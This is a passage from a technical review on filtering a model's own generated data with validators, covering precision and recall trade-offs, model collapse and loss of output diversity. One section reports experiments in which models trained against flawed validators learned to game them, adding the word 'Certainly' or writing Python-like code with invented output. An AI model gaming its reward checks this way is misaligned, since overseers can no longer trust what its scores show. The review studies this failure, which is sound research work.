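| 67 accepted by the lenient check | 8.6 |
| 67 accepted by the strict check (round 1) | 13.6 |
| 67 accepted by the strict check, written by a later student | 22.4 |
| Round 2 of the strict loop | 30.9 |
| Round 3 of the strict loop | 42.2 |

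Replacing the strict check with the lenient one erased the first-round gain, because 54 of the 67 added projects did not launch cleanly. Extra training on game code alone does not explain the gain from the strict check, since repeating the reference projects made the student worse. Adding eight strictly checked projects instead of 67 still raised the launch rate to 11.3%.

The strict filter required more computing time. It accepted 73 of 888 projects, so the generator has to write about twelve times as many candidates as under the lenient check to get the same number of accepted projects. The extra computation shrinks as the student improves. In a parallel experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose from 4.6% to 17.5% during the loop.

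A game can launch without implementing its description, so the team also had a language model, which they didn't use in training, judge whether each project did what its description said. The number of projects that both launched and matched their description rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates. But the number that launched rose faster, so the share of launching projects that matched their description fell from about 57% to 34%. The loop improved what the validator checks more than what a player would care about. Part of the drop may come from the judge, which approved only 19 of the 25 reference projects.

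### The price of each kind of error

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of precision more exactly on APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 reference solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first attempt. They then built five training sets, each with 1,300 of the model's own programs for the training problems, replacing a larger share of the correct programs with wrong ones in each successive set. The results are averages over 23 training runs.

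| Correct programs in the training set (%) | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Gain if proportional to precision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50 | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision, so a half-correct set gives about half the gain of a clean one. A program counts as correct if it passes all the APPS tests. The student is also scored on tests from the same collection, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that those tests miss.

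A second experiment compared the effects of false negatives and false positives. The model wrote 48 candidate programs per problem, and every training set contained 944 of these programs, with the same number for each problem. Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct candidates before choosing the programs changed the student's score by −0.03 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.74 to +0.63. Making a quarter of the programs in the training set wrong lowered the score by 1.58 points (0.95 to 2.23).

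The wrong programs did harm beyond taking places from correct ones. A follow-up removed the 236 wrong programs without replacing them, leaving a training set of 708 correct ones. The student scored 0.91 points lower than with a full set of 944 correct programs, a difference that could be chance. With the wrong programs included, it scored 2.17 points lower than with the full correct set. Filling the empty places with copies of the remaining correct programs removed the loss entirely.

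Generating more candidates did not make up for a poor filter. When the filter kept only fully correct programs, drawing 32 candidates per problem instead of 8 raised the score by 1.62 points. When it kept programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all of them, the extra candidates had no clear effect. The strict filter with 8 candidates beat this partial filter with 32 by 1.78 points.

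The two studies' threshold results are therefore less contradictory than they look. A program that fails an APPS test is nearly always wrong, but one that fails a test written by DeepSeek-V3 may be right. Zhou and colleagues also tried accepting every program that passed at least half of the tests, and this looser filter came within about 1 point of the strict one. The gap is small enough that the looser filter could easily do better if the tests were worse.

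The ranking of the two errors may not hold for reinforcement learning. If a filter rejects a correct program, the student never trains on it. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake lowers the program's reward, so training makes the student less likely to write such programs. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using reinforcement learning, with error rates of 25%. Judged by the true tests, 69.6% of the student's training attempts were correct with an accurate validator, 62.9% with false positives and 60.8% with false negatives. On held-out problems, the difference between the two kinds of error was too uncertain to show which is worse.

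*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the usual ranking at lower error rates, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. In its reinforcement-learning experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10% false negatives lowered the average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training runs in which a validator with high recall still gave poor rewards, but says these runs do not establish that false positives are inherently more harmful.

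### Random and systematic rejections

The two main studies are consistent with each other if the effect of rejecting good programs depends on which ones the validator rejects, not only on how many. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If errors are random, every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, or every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. Systematic errors depend on the question or the answer, as when a validator rejects correct answers in one format.

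Suppose a generator has written ten correct programs for each of 100 problems, 20 of which are hard. Two validators each accept 800 of the 1,000 programs and no wrong ones, so both have a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. The first rejects 200 programs at random, which leaves about eight per problem. The chance that it rejects all ten for a given problem is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The second rejects every program for the 20 hard problems. If the developer trains on two programs per problem, the first validator's training set covers all 100 problems and the second's covers 80. Adding more programs for the easy problems would make the second set as large as the first, but it would still contain no hard problems.

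Even random rejections of correct programs are harmless only when a problem has many of them. If the validator rejects each correct program with probability r, a problem with m correct programs disappears from the data with probability rᵐ. At the highest rejection rate that Zhou and colleagues tried, r = 0.75, a problem with ten correct programs would disappear 6% of the time, one with two 56% of the time, and one with a single correct program 75% of the time. Hard problems have few correct candidates almost by definition, so they disappear first, even though the validator treats every correct program alike.

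The experiment on false negatives avoided this loss by design, because every training set kept the same number of programs for each problem. It shows that a developer can discard spare correct programs, but it doesn't show that recall is unimportant. The study by Gureja and colleagues didn't fix the number of programs per problem, so each extra test removed more hard problems from the students' training data, and the developer replaced them with programs for easier ones.

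A developer can't tell from average error rates which kinds of correct answers a filter rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite a scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. It could be an excellent filter if those rejections are spread evenly and candidates take little compute to generate. But if the rejections fall mainly on the hardest questions, as they did for one of the validators described earlier, the student will rarely train on those questions.

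No experiment in either study tests this explanation directly. Such a test would train students on equal numbers of programs accepted by two validators with equal precision and recall. One validator would reject correct programs at random, and the other would reject them mostly on hard problems. The existing experiments do show that both parts of the explanation have some effect of their own, since problem difficulty mattered when training set size was fixed and correctness mattered when the problems were fixed. On the 173 APPS problems for which all of Zhou and colleagues' filters had accepted programs, the strict filter still beat the partial one by 3.3 points.

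There is weaker evidence that losing unusual solutions does harm when the problems themselves stay in the data. Gureja and colleagues found that training on two or five different solutions per problem worked better than training on one, but the larger number of examples may explain the gain. In the APPS follow-up, copies of the surviving correct programs worked as well as a full set of correct programs, which suggests that variety within a problem added little. Both experiments measured pass@1, and the harm from losing alternative solutions might appear only at higher values of k, where self-training often hurts performance.

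More sampling can repair random losses, since another attempt may produce a correct program that the validator accepts, but it can't repair a failure that occurs every time. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) describes this problem in data for models that call tools, where the usual method runs a teacher and keeps only its successful attempts. A failed attempt often gets most of the calls right but misses one action that the situation requires, and the same teacher misses it on every retry. The hardest scenarios are therefore missing from the data. The validator correctly rejects these attempts, but the student's training data has the same gap as if correct attempts had been rejected.

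Students can sometimes adapt to systematic false negatives. Egashira and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on decimal addition and subtraction, with a validator that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then learned almost as well as they did with an accurate validator, but later in training. Changing the format would not help if the validator rejected every answer to a certain kind of problem. Students also cannot adapt when they train on a dataset that was filtered once, because the accepted examples are fixed before training begins.

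Systematic false positives were more dangerous in the same experiments. When the validator also accepted answers that were close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, kept their reasoning mostly sound and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they began writing Python-like code with invented output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. A low false-positive rate at the start of training did not rule out such a collapse.

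### When filtering brought no gain

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from filtering by tests in *OpenThoughts*, a large study of training data for reasoning models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been pretrained and post-trained. From a pool of 45,000 questions and answers, GPT-4o-mini identified the answers that contained Python code and wrote a test for each. The researchers then compared training on 16,000 examples, with the Python answers that failed removed, against training on 16,000 chosen at random.

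| Benchmark | Filtered by tests | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| CodeElo | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| CodeForces | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The filtered set did slightly worse on all three. Gureja and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their study, and their findings suggest an explanation. A fairly weak model wrote the tests, nobody checked them, and they may have removed harder problems. Guha and colleagues do not report how many examples failed or how difficult those were, so this explanation is a guess.

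Other filters did little better. In separate experiments, the team generated 63,200 answers for each subject, mostly with the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and trained student models on 31,600 that passed a given filter. In mathematics, training on a random half gave an average score of 64.8, compared with 62.3 for answers that matched the majority and 61.4 for answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. In programming, the majority filter beat a random half by 26.6 to 25.1, but training on all the answers gave 27.4. A developer who has already generated the answers gains nothing by discarding half of them in this way. The team therefore used no answer filter in the final version of the dataset, which has 1.2 million examples.

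A stricter filter may even have done harm. For an earlier dataset, the team tried two ways of checking mathematical answers against the known ones. Filtering with a language model left 114,000 examples, while filtering with a rule-based program left 83,000. Under the same scoring method, students trained on the two sets scored 89.0% and 82.2% on MATH-500, respectively. The gap could arise because rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms, but the smaller dataset could also explain it.

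The same dataset contained proof questions, which a program that compares final answers can't check properly. Removing them lowered the average score from 41.9 to 39.4. This is a direct example of a filter removing a whole category, but the results were mixed. The loss was mostly in programming, the change in mathematics was within the margin of error, and the science score rose.

The strength of the generator may also explain the lack of a gain. By the precision formula given earlier, a filter can raise precision much more when most candidates are bad than when most are good. Only 8% of the game projects launched cleanly before filtering, while DeepSeek-R1 answers a much larger share of its questions correctly. If 80% of its answers are right, and a filter accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, precision rises only from 80% to 89%. The filter would also discard a fifth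 of the correct answers, which could cancel the benefit, especially if those answers were to hard questions.

Wrong answers may also do less harm when they come with long reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that students performed about equally well whether they were trained on reasoning that ended in a correct answer or a wrong one. This held with several teachers and on newer benchmarks. The paper attributes the result to students learning a general pattern of reasoning, which both kinds of example contain. A long solution can be mostly sound despite a wrong last step, unlike a game script, which may not run at all if one line is unreadable.

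Validation can still help with reasoning data. Guha and colleagues also trained student models on the earlier dataset with and without checking its answers. Checking lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5. They don't explain why the effect reversed. The 7-billion-parameter result is more relevant to anyone training a small model, and it means that each filter needs to be tested against an unfiltered sample of the same size.

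## What happens when a model is retrained on its own accepted outputs

Most of the filtering experiments so far trained a student once, on a fixed set of accepted examples. In self-training, the new student generates the next round's candidates, so each round starts from the mistakes of the one before. Results often improve in the first few rounds, as with the Godot games, where the share of projects that launched cleanly rose in all three rounds. Most of what researchers know about later rounds comes from theorems about models far simpler than a language model. These theorems can still separate causes that are hard to tell apart in an experiment.

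### Retraining without a filter

If a model's only parameter is an average estimated from n real measurements with variance σ², the expected squared error of that estimate is σ²/n. The model then generates n synthetic measurements around its estimate, with the same variance, and a second model is trained only on those. The second estimate differs randomly from the first, which adds another σ²/n to the expected squared error. Each later round adds the same amount and doesn't correct the earlier errors, so after k rounds of retraining the total is (k + 1)σ²/n.

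*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats retraining a model on its own outputs as a random walk and derives how large the synthetic samples must be to prevent collapse. It also shows that collapse happens much sooner when the estimation method has a large bias.

The same sampling error removes rare outputs, which is the early form of collapse that Shumailov and colleagues describe. If 1% of a model's outputs are of some rare kind and the next model trains on 100 of its outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 are of that kind. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that rare outputs can disappear while loss and accuracy look stable or improve.

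Much of the damage comes from discarding the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studies training each model on the original real data plus all the synthetic data generated so far. In the one-parameter example, the synthetic measurements from round k make up only 1/(k + 1) of the data, so only that fraction of their sampling error carries into the average. The expected squared error becomes (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)σ²/n, where the sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the expected squared error is 1.56σ²/n if all the data is kept, compared with 11σ²/n if each round's data replaces the last.

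*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models and in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. However, keeping and training on all the data takes more and more storage and compute. *Collapse or Thrive*, by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, found that when each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, quality still declines, but slowly. Real data need not make up most of the mixture. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), by Fu, Wang and colleagues, proved that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in transformers that learn a task from examples in their input.

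A student trained only on accepted synthetic data has no real data to keep in its training set when it is retrained. Fresh examples from a script could probably replace real data, since their distribution does not depend on the student. If the student is the only generator, any correction has to come from the validator.

### How accurate the validator has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when an imperfect validator is enough for one round of training. In their model, a generator labels points as belonging to one of two classes and gets a share e of the labels wrong. The validator accepts a share T of the correct labels and a share F of the wrong ones, as in the precision formula given earlier. The student is a linear classifier that trains on an unlimited supply of accepted points. Feng and colleagues define a breakdown point,

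p* = T / (T + F),

and prove that the student becomes perfect if e is below p* and gets every label backwards if e is above it.

The condition e < p* is equivalent to (1 − e)T > eF, so more than half of the accepted labels must be correct. Without a filter, T equals F and p* is 0.5. If a validator accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, p* is 0.75, so the student can learn the task perfectly from a generator that is wrong less than three quarters of the time.

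In the APPS coding experiments, the benefit fell in proportion to precision, without a sudden switch. The switch depends on having unlimited data and only two labels. With two labels, all wrong labels push the student in the same direction. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with limited data and a weak validator, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more.

They then tested p* on a task with exact answers, finding the eigenvalues of a 5×5 symmetric matrix (five numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space). The generator was a transformer trained on 200,000 solved examples, and its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. But the model often failed to pick out a good candidate, as the one it rated most probable was within 1% for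 only 19.2% of matrices.

Feng and colleagues then trained new transformers, the students, from scratch on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without a filter, even a student trained on 10 million answers was worse than the generator. With a perfect validator, the student was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. They also tried validators that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The student overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting 54% of wrong answers.

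The paper describes 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, where the theory places the turning point, but the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of almost 80%. At the observed turning point, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct. A likely reason for this tolerance of wrong answers is that many of them were near misses, since 66.9% of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth. The perfect validator has to compute the eigenvalues itself, so a developer who had one could train on its answers directly.

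In the other experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama-2-7B, to summarise news. They trained it on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. They scored each generated summary by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the summary shares with the human one. A model trained on the best-scoring eighth of the synthetic summaries did better than one trained on all the human summaries. This validator used every human summary, so the result shows the value of selection when the answers are already known.

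Another selection method used no human summaries, only how probable a model found each generated summary. Selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator, worked about as well as choosing at random. Selection by the generator itself produced a student that beat the generator. The measured values of p* matched this ranking, and a developer can estimate p* from a small labelled sample before training. A validator's usefulness depends on whether it can spot a particular generator's errors, and being good at the task does not guarantee that.

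Self-selection failed on eigenvalues but worked on summaries, probably because the model selected different things in the two experiments. For eigenvalues, it chose among its answers to one fixed problem. For summaries, it chose which articles to learn from, including many not in its original training set. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to these new articles.

### Retraining converges to the validator

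A single round does not show where repeated filtering leads. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, answer this for linear regression, where an outcome y depends on a list of inputs x:

y = xᵀθ* + ξ.

Here θ* is the list of true coefficients, one for each input, and ξ is random noise with variance σ². For example, y might be the price of a flat, and x its size and age. The validator has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts an example if

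|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, σ_c is an allowance for noise and r sets the strictness. A smaller r means fewer acceptances. The model assumes that the true coefficients lie within a distance r of the centre. The validator's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The student never learns θ_c or r, only whether the validator accepted each example.

Training begins with an ordinary least-squares fit to real data. In each round, the current model generates outcomes for a set of inputs, the validator filters them, and a new model fits only the accepted examples. Yi and colleagues choose inputs that split the problem into separate estimates of single numbers. For each number, the model generates values scattered around its current estimate, and the validator accepts those that fall in an interval. If the estimate is below the interval's centre, the validator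 rejects more low values than high ones, so the average of the accepted values moves up towards the centre.

After one round, the expected squared error has three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + verification bias.

Synthetic variance is the noise from generating a finite number of examples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number accepted. Verification variance is the sampling error from the real data that remains after the filter reduces it. Verification bias is the squared systematic shift caused by the validator's errors. Filtering helps when the variance it removes is greater than the bias it adds.

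Suppose a model has estimated one number from 100 real measurements, with an expected squared error of 0.0100σ², where σ is the standard deviation. It then retrains on 1,000 values that a validator accepted because they were within σ of its centre. If the centre is exactly right, the formula gives an expected squared error of about 0.0011σ², a ninefold improvement. If the centre is off by 0.1σ, the bias adds 0.0050σ² and retraining still helps. If it is off by 0.2σ, the bias adds 0.0201σ² and the error more than doubles. The typical error of the original estimate was 0.1σ, so in this example the validator's centre has to be about as accurate as that estimate for retraining to help.

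For repeated rounds, Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖θ̂ₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ̂₀ − θ_c‖² + pσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ,

where θ̂ₖ is the estimate after k rounds, p is now the number of coefficients, nⱼ is the number of accepted examples per coefficient in round j, and the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The contraction factor ρ is between 0 and 1. The first term, which depends on the starting point, therefore shrinks geometrically. The second term is accumulated noise, and it vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The distances in this formula are all measured from θ_c. The truth, θ*, does not appear in it, so the estimate converges to the validator's centre wherever the truth is.

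Suppose the true value is 1.0, the validator's centre is 1.2 and the starting estimate is 0.5. If there is no noise and each round leaves 80% of the distance to the centre, the estimate after k rounds is 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.8ᵏ, which approaches 1.2 rather than the true value.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Distance from the validator's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
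| 2 | 0.752 | 0.248 | 0.448 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.087 | 0.287 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.229 |
| 6 | 1.016 | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| 7 | 1.053 | 0.053 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 1.192 | 0.192 | 0.008 |

The error falls almost to zero by round six, as the estimate passes the true value on its way to the validator's centre, and then grows towards 0.2. The estimate gets closer to the centre in every round, so the validator would accept a growing share of the outputs throughout. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would see steady progress and not notice that the error had started to grow. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar failure when models revise their answers in response to a validator, in which the validator's scores rise while accuracy stagnates.

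With an unbiased validator, the estimate converges to the true value over repeated rounds of retraining. One round is not enough, even with unlimited synthetic data, because each pass through the filter removes only part of the original sampling error. With a strongly biased validator, the model ends up worse than it started. The validator's strictness affects how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to. Without a validator, the estimate follows the random walk described earlier.

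A one-sided validator is worse still. Yi and colleagues show that if a validator rejects values above some limit but accepts everything below it, the estimate drifts down without bound. A text filter that rejected answers for being too short, but never for being too long, might similarly cause answers to keep getting longer.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits. They first trained the generator, a variational autoencoder (a small network that learns to compress and reconstruct images), on only 500 real images. The validator was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the validator rated most real, and retrained the generator on those alone. Selecting images separately for each digit kept the easy digits from dominating the training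 data.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. The best retrained generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. Retraining without the filter made the images much worse.

The validator in the best run had trained on the 60,000 real images, so the generator recovered much of what it could have learned from those images through accept-or-reject decisions alone. Validators trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator had started with all 60,000 images, the filter prevented collapse but brought no improvement, because the validator could add no new information.

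A second measure, the negative evidence lower bound, followed the predicted pattern of improvement and then decline. It measures roughly how badly the model accounts for held-out real images, so lower is better. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened to about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Yi and colleagues tried adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images in each round. The larger amounts brought faster early progress, but all three runs ended at about the same value. FID kept improving while this measure worsened because the validator checked whether each image looked real, not how well the set represented all the ways people write digits.

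This validator also differs from the theorem's, which applies the same limits in every round. This one keeps a fixed share of each batch, so its standard rises as the generator improves. Theory and experiment therefore agree only in the general pattern.

Many validators have only partial knowledge of the task. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations such as hospitals whose validators have each seen a small and unrepresentative part of the data, which biases their selection too. In Yi and colleagues' terms, each hospital's validator would pull the model towards a different centre.

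In their language experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2, a pretrained model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of a news summarisation dataset. They then ran 15 rounds in which the model summarised the training articles and was retrained on the best eighth of its summaries. Its scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas without this filter they fluctuated around the starting value. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) also reports that Gemma 2B, another pretrained model, improved at summarisation when retrained with selective feedback.

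The SmolLM2 result is weak evidence for self-training without human data because the validator ranked summaries by their word overlap with the human-written references. Overlap was also the test measure, so the experiment could not have detected harm from a bias in that measure.

### Strict thresholds and noisy generation

Even a validator with no bias can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also studies linear regression, but its validator has the exact true answer and accepts anything within a threshold δ of it. The model adds random noise of size τ to its answers, much as sampling at a higher temperature makes a language model's outputs more varied.

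Noise is useful. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, the model's estimate is 9.5, and answers within 0.1 of the correct one are accepted. With noise of size 0.05, the model will almost never produce an acceptable answer. With noise of size 0.5, about 10% of its answers fall between 9.9 and 10.1, and training on those corrects the estimate. On a second question, where the correct answer is also 10 but the model's estimate is 10.05, both noise levels produce acceptable answers. A model with too little noise therefore trains almost entirely on questions it can already answer.

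How much of the original error remains depends on the relative sizes of δ, τ and the original model's typical error, which is about √(d/n) for d coefficients estimated from n real examples. The table covers the case where training updates all the coefficients, and its results hold up to constant factors.

| Order of sizes | Share of the original squared error that survives |
|---|---|
| Threshold larger than original error | (δ/τ)⁴, or all of it if τ is below δ |
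| Threshold < original error < noise | (δ/τ)⁴ |
| Threshold < noise < original error | (δ/τ)⁴, but few examples pass and they vary less |
| Noise < threshold < original error | All of it |

If the noise is four times the threshold, on the order of 1/256 of the candidates are accepted. As noise increases, the training set shrinks, and eventually the added sampling error outweighs the gain. The best noise level is therefore intermediate, and it rises with the number of candidates the developer can generate.

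Some forms of fine-tuning update only part of a model. Sheen and Zhou represent this by freezing some of the coefficients, which changes the effect of a stricter threshold. When noise exceeds the original error, tightening the threshold first reduces the error and then raises it. Errors in the frozen coefficients remain and act as extra noise in the accepted examples, and a very strict threshold leaves too few examples to average that noise out.

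Sheen and Zhou extend the analysis to repeated rounds with all coefficients updated. The original error shrinks geometrically if the threshold is small compared with the noise, but cannot shrink quickly if the threshold is large. With an exact validator, the model may improve slowly, whereas the biased validator of Yi and colleagues can lead it to the wrong solution.

### Information from outside the loop

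The validators in these studies all use information that the student lacks. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) considers a model that filters its own outputs by its internal confidence, with no external check. The paper proves that errors grow exponentially in recursive training without enough real data, and that under the theorem's conditions self-verification can prevent collapse even when all the training data are synthetic.

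Such a filter helps only if the model is more confident in its good outputs than in its bad ones, which is doubtful for some small language models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 4B by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence the model stated in words scored 0.554, a measure computed from its output probabilities scored 0.701, and a simple classifier applied to its internal activations scored 0.837. The choice of confidence score therefore matters a great deal, but in the eigenvalue experiment even the output probabilities did not help the model choose among its own answers.

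Preventing collapse is also a weaker result than improvement. Li and colleagues express their limit on closed loops, described earlier, in terms of mutual information, I(X; Z), which measures how much the model's state Z reveals about the task X. For a loop with an outside signal S, such as a validator's decisions, the limit after one more round is

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The last term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what the model already contains. In a closed loop it is zero, so the information cannot increase. With a fixed validator, it shrinks as the student learns the information the validator holds. This fits the levelling off in the digit and summary experiments, and the fact that the filter did not improve a generator already trained on all 60,000 real digits.

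The inequality sets an upper limit on information but does not guarantee accuracy. In the worked example, the validator's centre of 1.2 is informative about the truth, since anyone who knew it was 0.2 too high could correct for it. The student is not given this offset, so it converges to the wrong number.

Li and colleagues also require the outside signal to stay fixed while the student changes. They trained a judge model to infer a user's requirements from a conversation and check whether a reply met them, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgements. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms still sounded plausible, so the drift could not be detected from inside the loop. A student that acts as its own validator over many rounds could drift in the same way.

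### Assumptions that fail for language models

Regression has a single correct set of coefficients, and the theorem measures results by their distance from it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model. A validator for code or proofs also has no single centre, because it accepts every program that passes its tests. Students that behave very differently can therefore all pass, including one that no longer produces most of the valid solutions. The theorem does not determine which of these students retraining would produce.

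The regression models also assume that every acceptable output has a reasonable chance of appearing. Normally distributed noise can reach any value, and Yi and colleagues assume that the same number of accepted examples is available for every coefficient. But a small language model may never solve a hard problem, in which case the accepted data contain no examples that could correct it on that problem. Feng and colleagues also assume that the validator's decisions on different examples are independent, which is false when the validator makes the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind.

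Randomness also affects text differently from regression, where noise is equally likely to move an answer up or down and so often cancels the model's error. Raising a language model's temperature makes less likely words more common, and a more random proof is usually wrong. Two experiments also fit poorly with the prediction that a filter achieves little without added noise. The eigenvalue generator and SmolLM2 both generated their most probable answer instead of sampling randomly, yet student models trained on the filtered answers improved substantially. A network may learn something from correct answers to easy questions that carries over to hard ones.

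Real training loops usually keep more earlier data than the theorem assumes. Yi and colleagues discard all earlier data after each round, whereas the game experiment kept its 111 reference projects and restarted from the original pretrained model every time, which limits how far errors can accumulate. The game experiment also ran for only three rounds, too few to show much about a long-run limit.

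Zhang's experiment, with five rounds of self-training on school mathematics, comes closer to testing the theory. After the first round, accuracy fell steadily without a filter on correctness, rose and then fell slightly when the filter checked only final answers, and kept rising when the filter also checked the reasoning. The theory predicts this order for no validator, a biased one and a less biased one. But the 0.8-point drop with the answer-only filter is small enough to be chance, and five rounds are too few to show whether accuracy would eventually have fallen with the reasoning checks too.

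## Why outputs become less varied, and what slows it

Most programming problems have many correct solutions. Retraining can change how often a student generates each one, even if every example in its training data is correct. Its outputs can become less varied because of the validator, chance or the training method.

### Selection by the validator

Li, Sun and Deng's formula for accepted data covers one round with a validator that accepts a given output either always or never. Now let a(x) be the probability that the validator accepts output x, and p(x) the model's original probability of generating it. If the student fits the accepted examples exactly, each round multiplies by a(x) again, so after k rounds

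p_k(x) ∝ p(x) · a(x)^k.

For example, suppose 60% of a student model's correct programs use loops, 30% use library functions and 10% use recursion. The validator accepts 90% of the first two kinds but only 30% of the recursive programs, because its time limit is too short for most of them.

| Rounds | Loops (%) | Library functions (%) | Recursion (%) | Correct programs the validator accepts (%) |
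|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 84.0 |
| 1 | 64.3 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 65.9 | 32.9 | 1.2 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 66.4 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 89.8 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 33.3 | 0.05 | 90.0 |

Recursion has almost vanished after five rounds. Loops and library functions keep their two-to-one ratio because the validator accepts both at the same rate. The overall acceptance rate rises, as it did in the regression example. Smaller differences in acceptance rate change the mix more slowly. If the validator accepted 90% of one kind and 85% of another, the ratio of the second to the first would take about 12 rounds to halve.

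The same pattern appears when people select the outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model a user who keeps one of K outputs, as users of image generators do. The chance of keeping an output is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) scores how much the user likes it. When K is large, each round multiplies p(x) by e^r(x), which plays the role of a(x). They prove that a model retrained only on the chosen outputs converges to the highest-scoring ones it could produce at the start, in their original proportions. The starting model therefore still matters, because it fixes the proportions among outputs tied for the highest score, whereas in the regression example the estimate converged to the validator's centre wherever it began.

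One experiment tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The generator was first trained on 50,000 real photographs. In each round, it produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 of them, selected using a score. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator came to produce almost nothing but airplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the score was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This score did not target any particular class, but the class proportions still became steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

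Mixing in fixed data limits the loss of variety. When real photographs made up two-thirds of each training set, the class proportions stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off. The theory also covers mixing in samples from the initial model, which requires no further human data. If half of every training set in the programming example kept the original 60/30/10 mix, recursion would settle at about 6% instead of vanishing. A small amount of fixed data may not be enough if the selector is hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited share of real photographs did not protect a CIFAR-10 generator from maliciously chosen images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to users whose tastes change along with the model, and also lists loss of diversity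 as a risk.

### Losses under a perfect validator

Under the formula, a perfect validator does not change the relative proportions of valid outputs, but real training departs from the formula in ways that still reduce variety.

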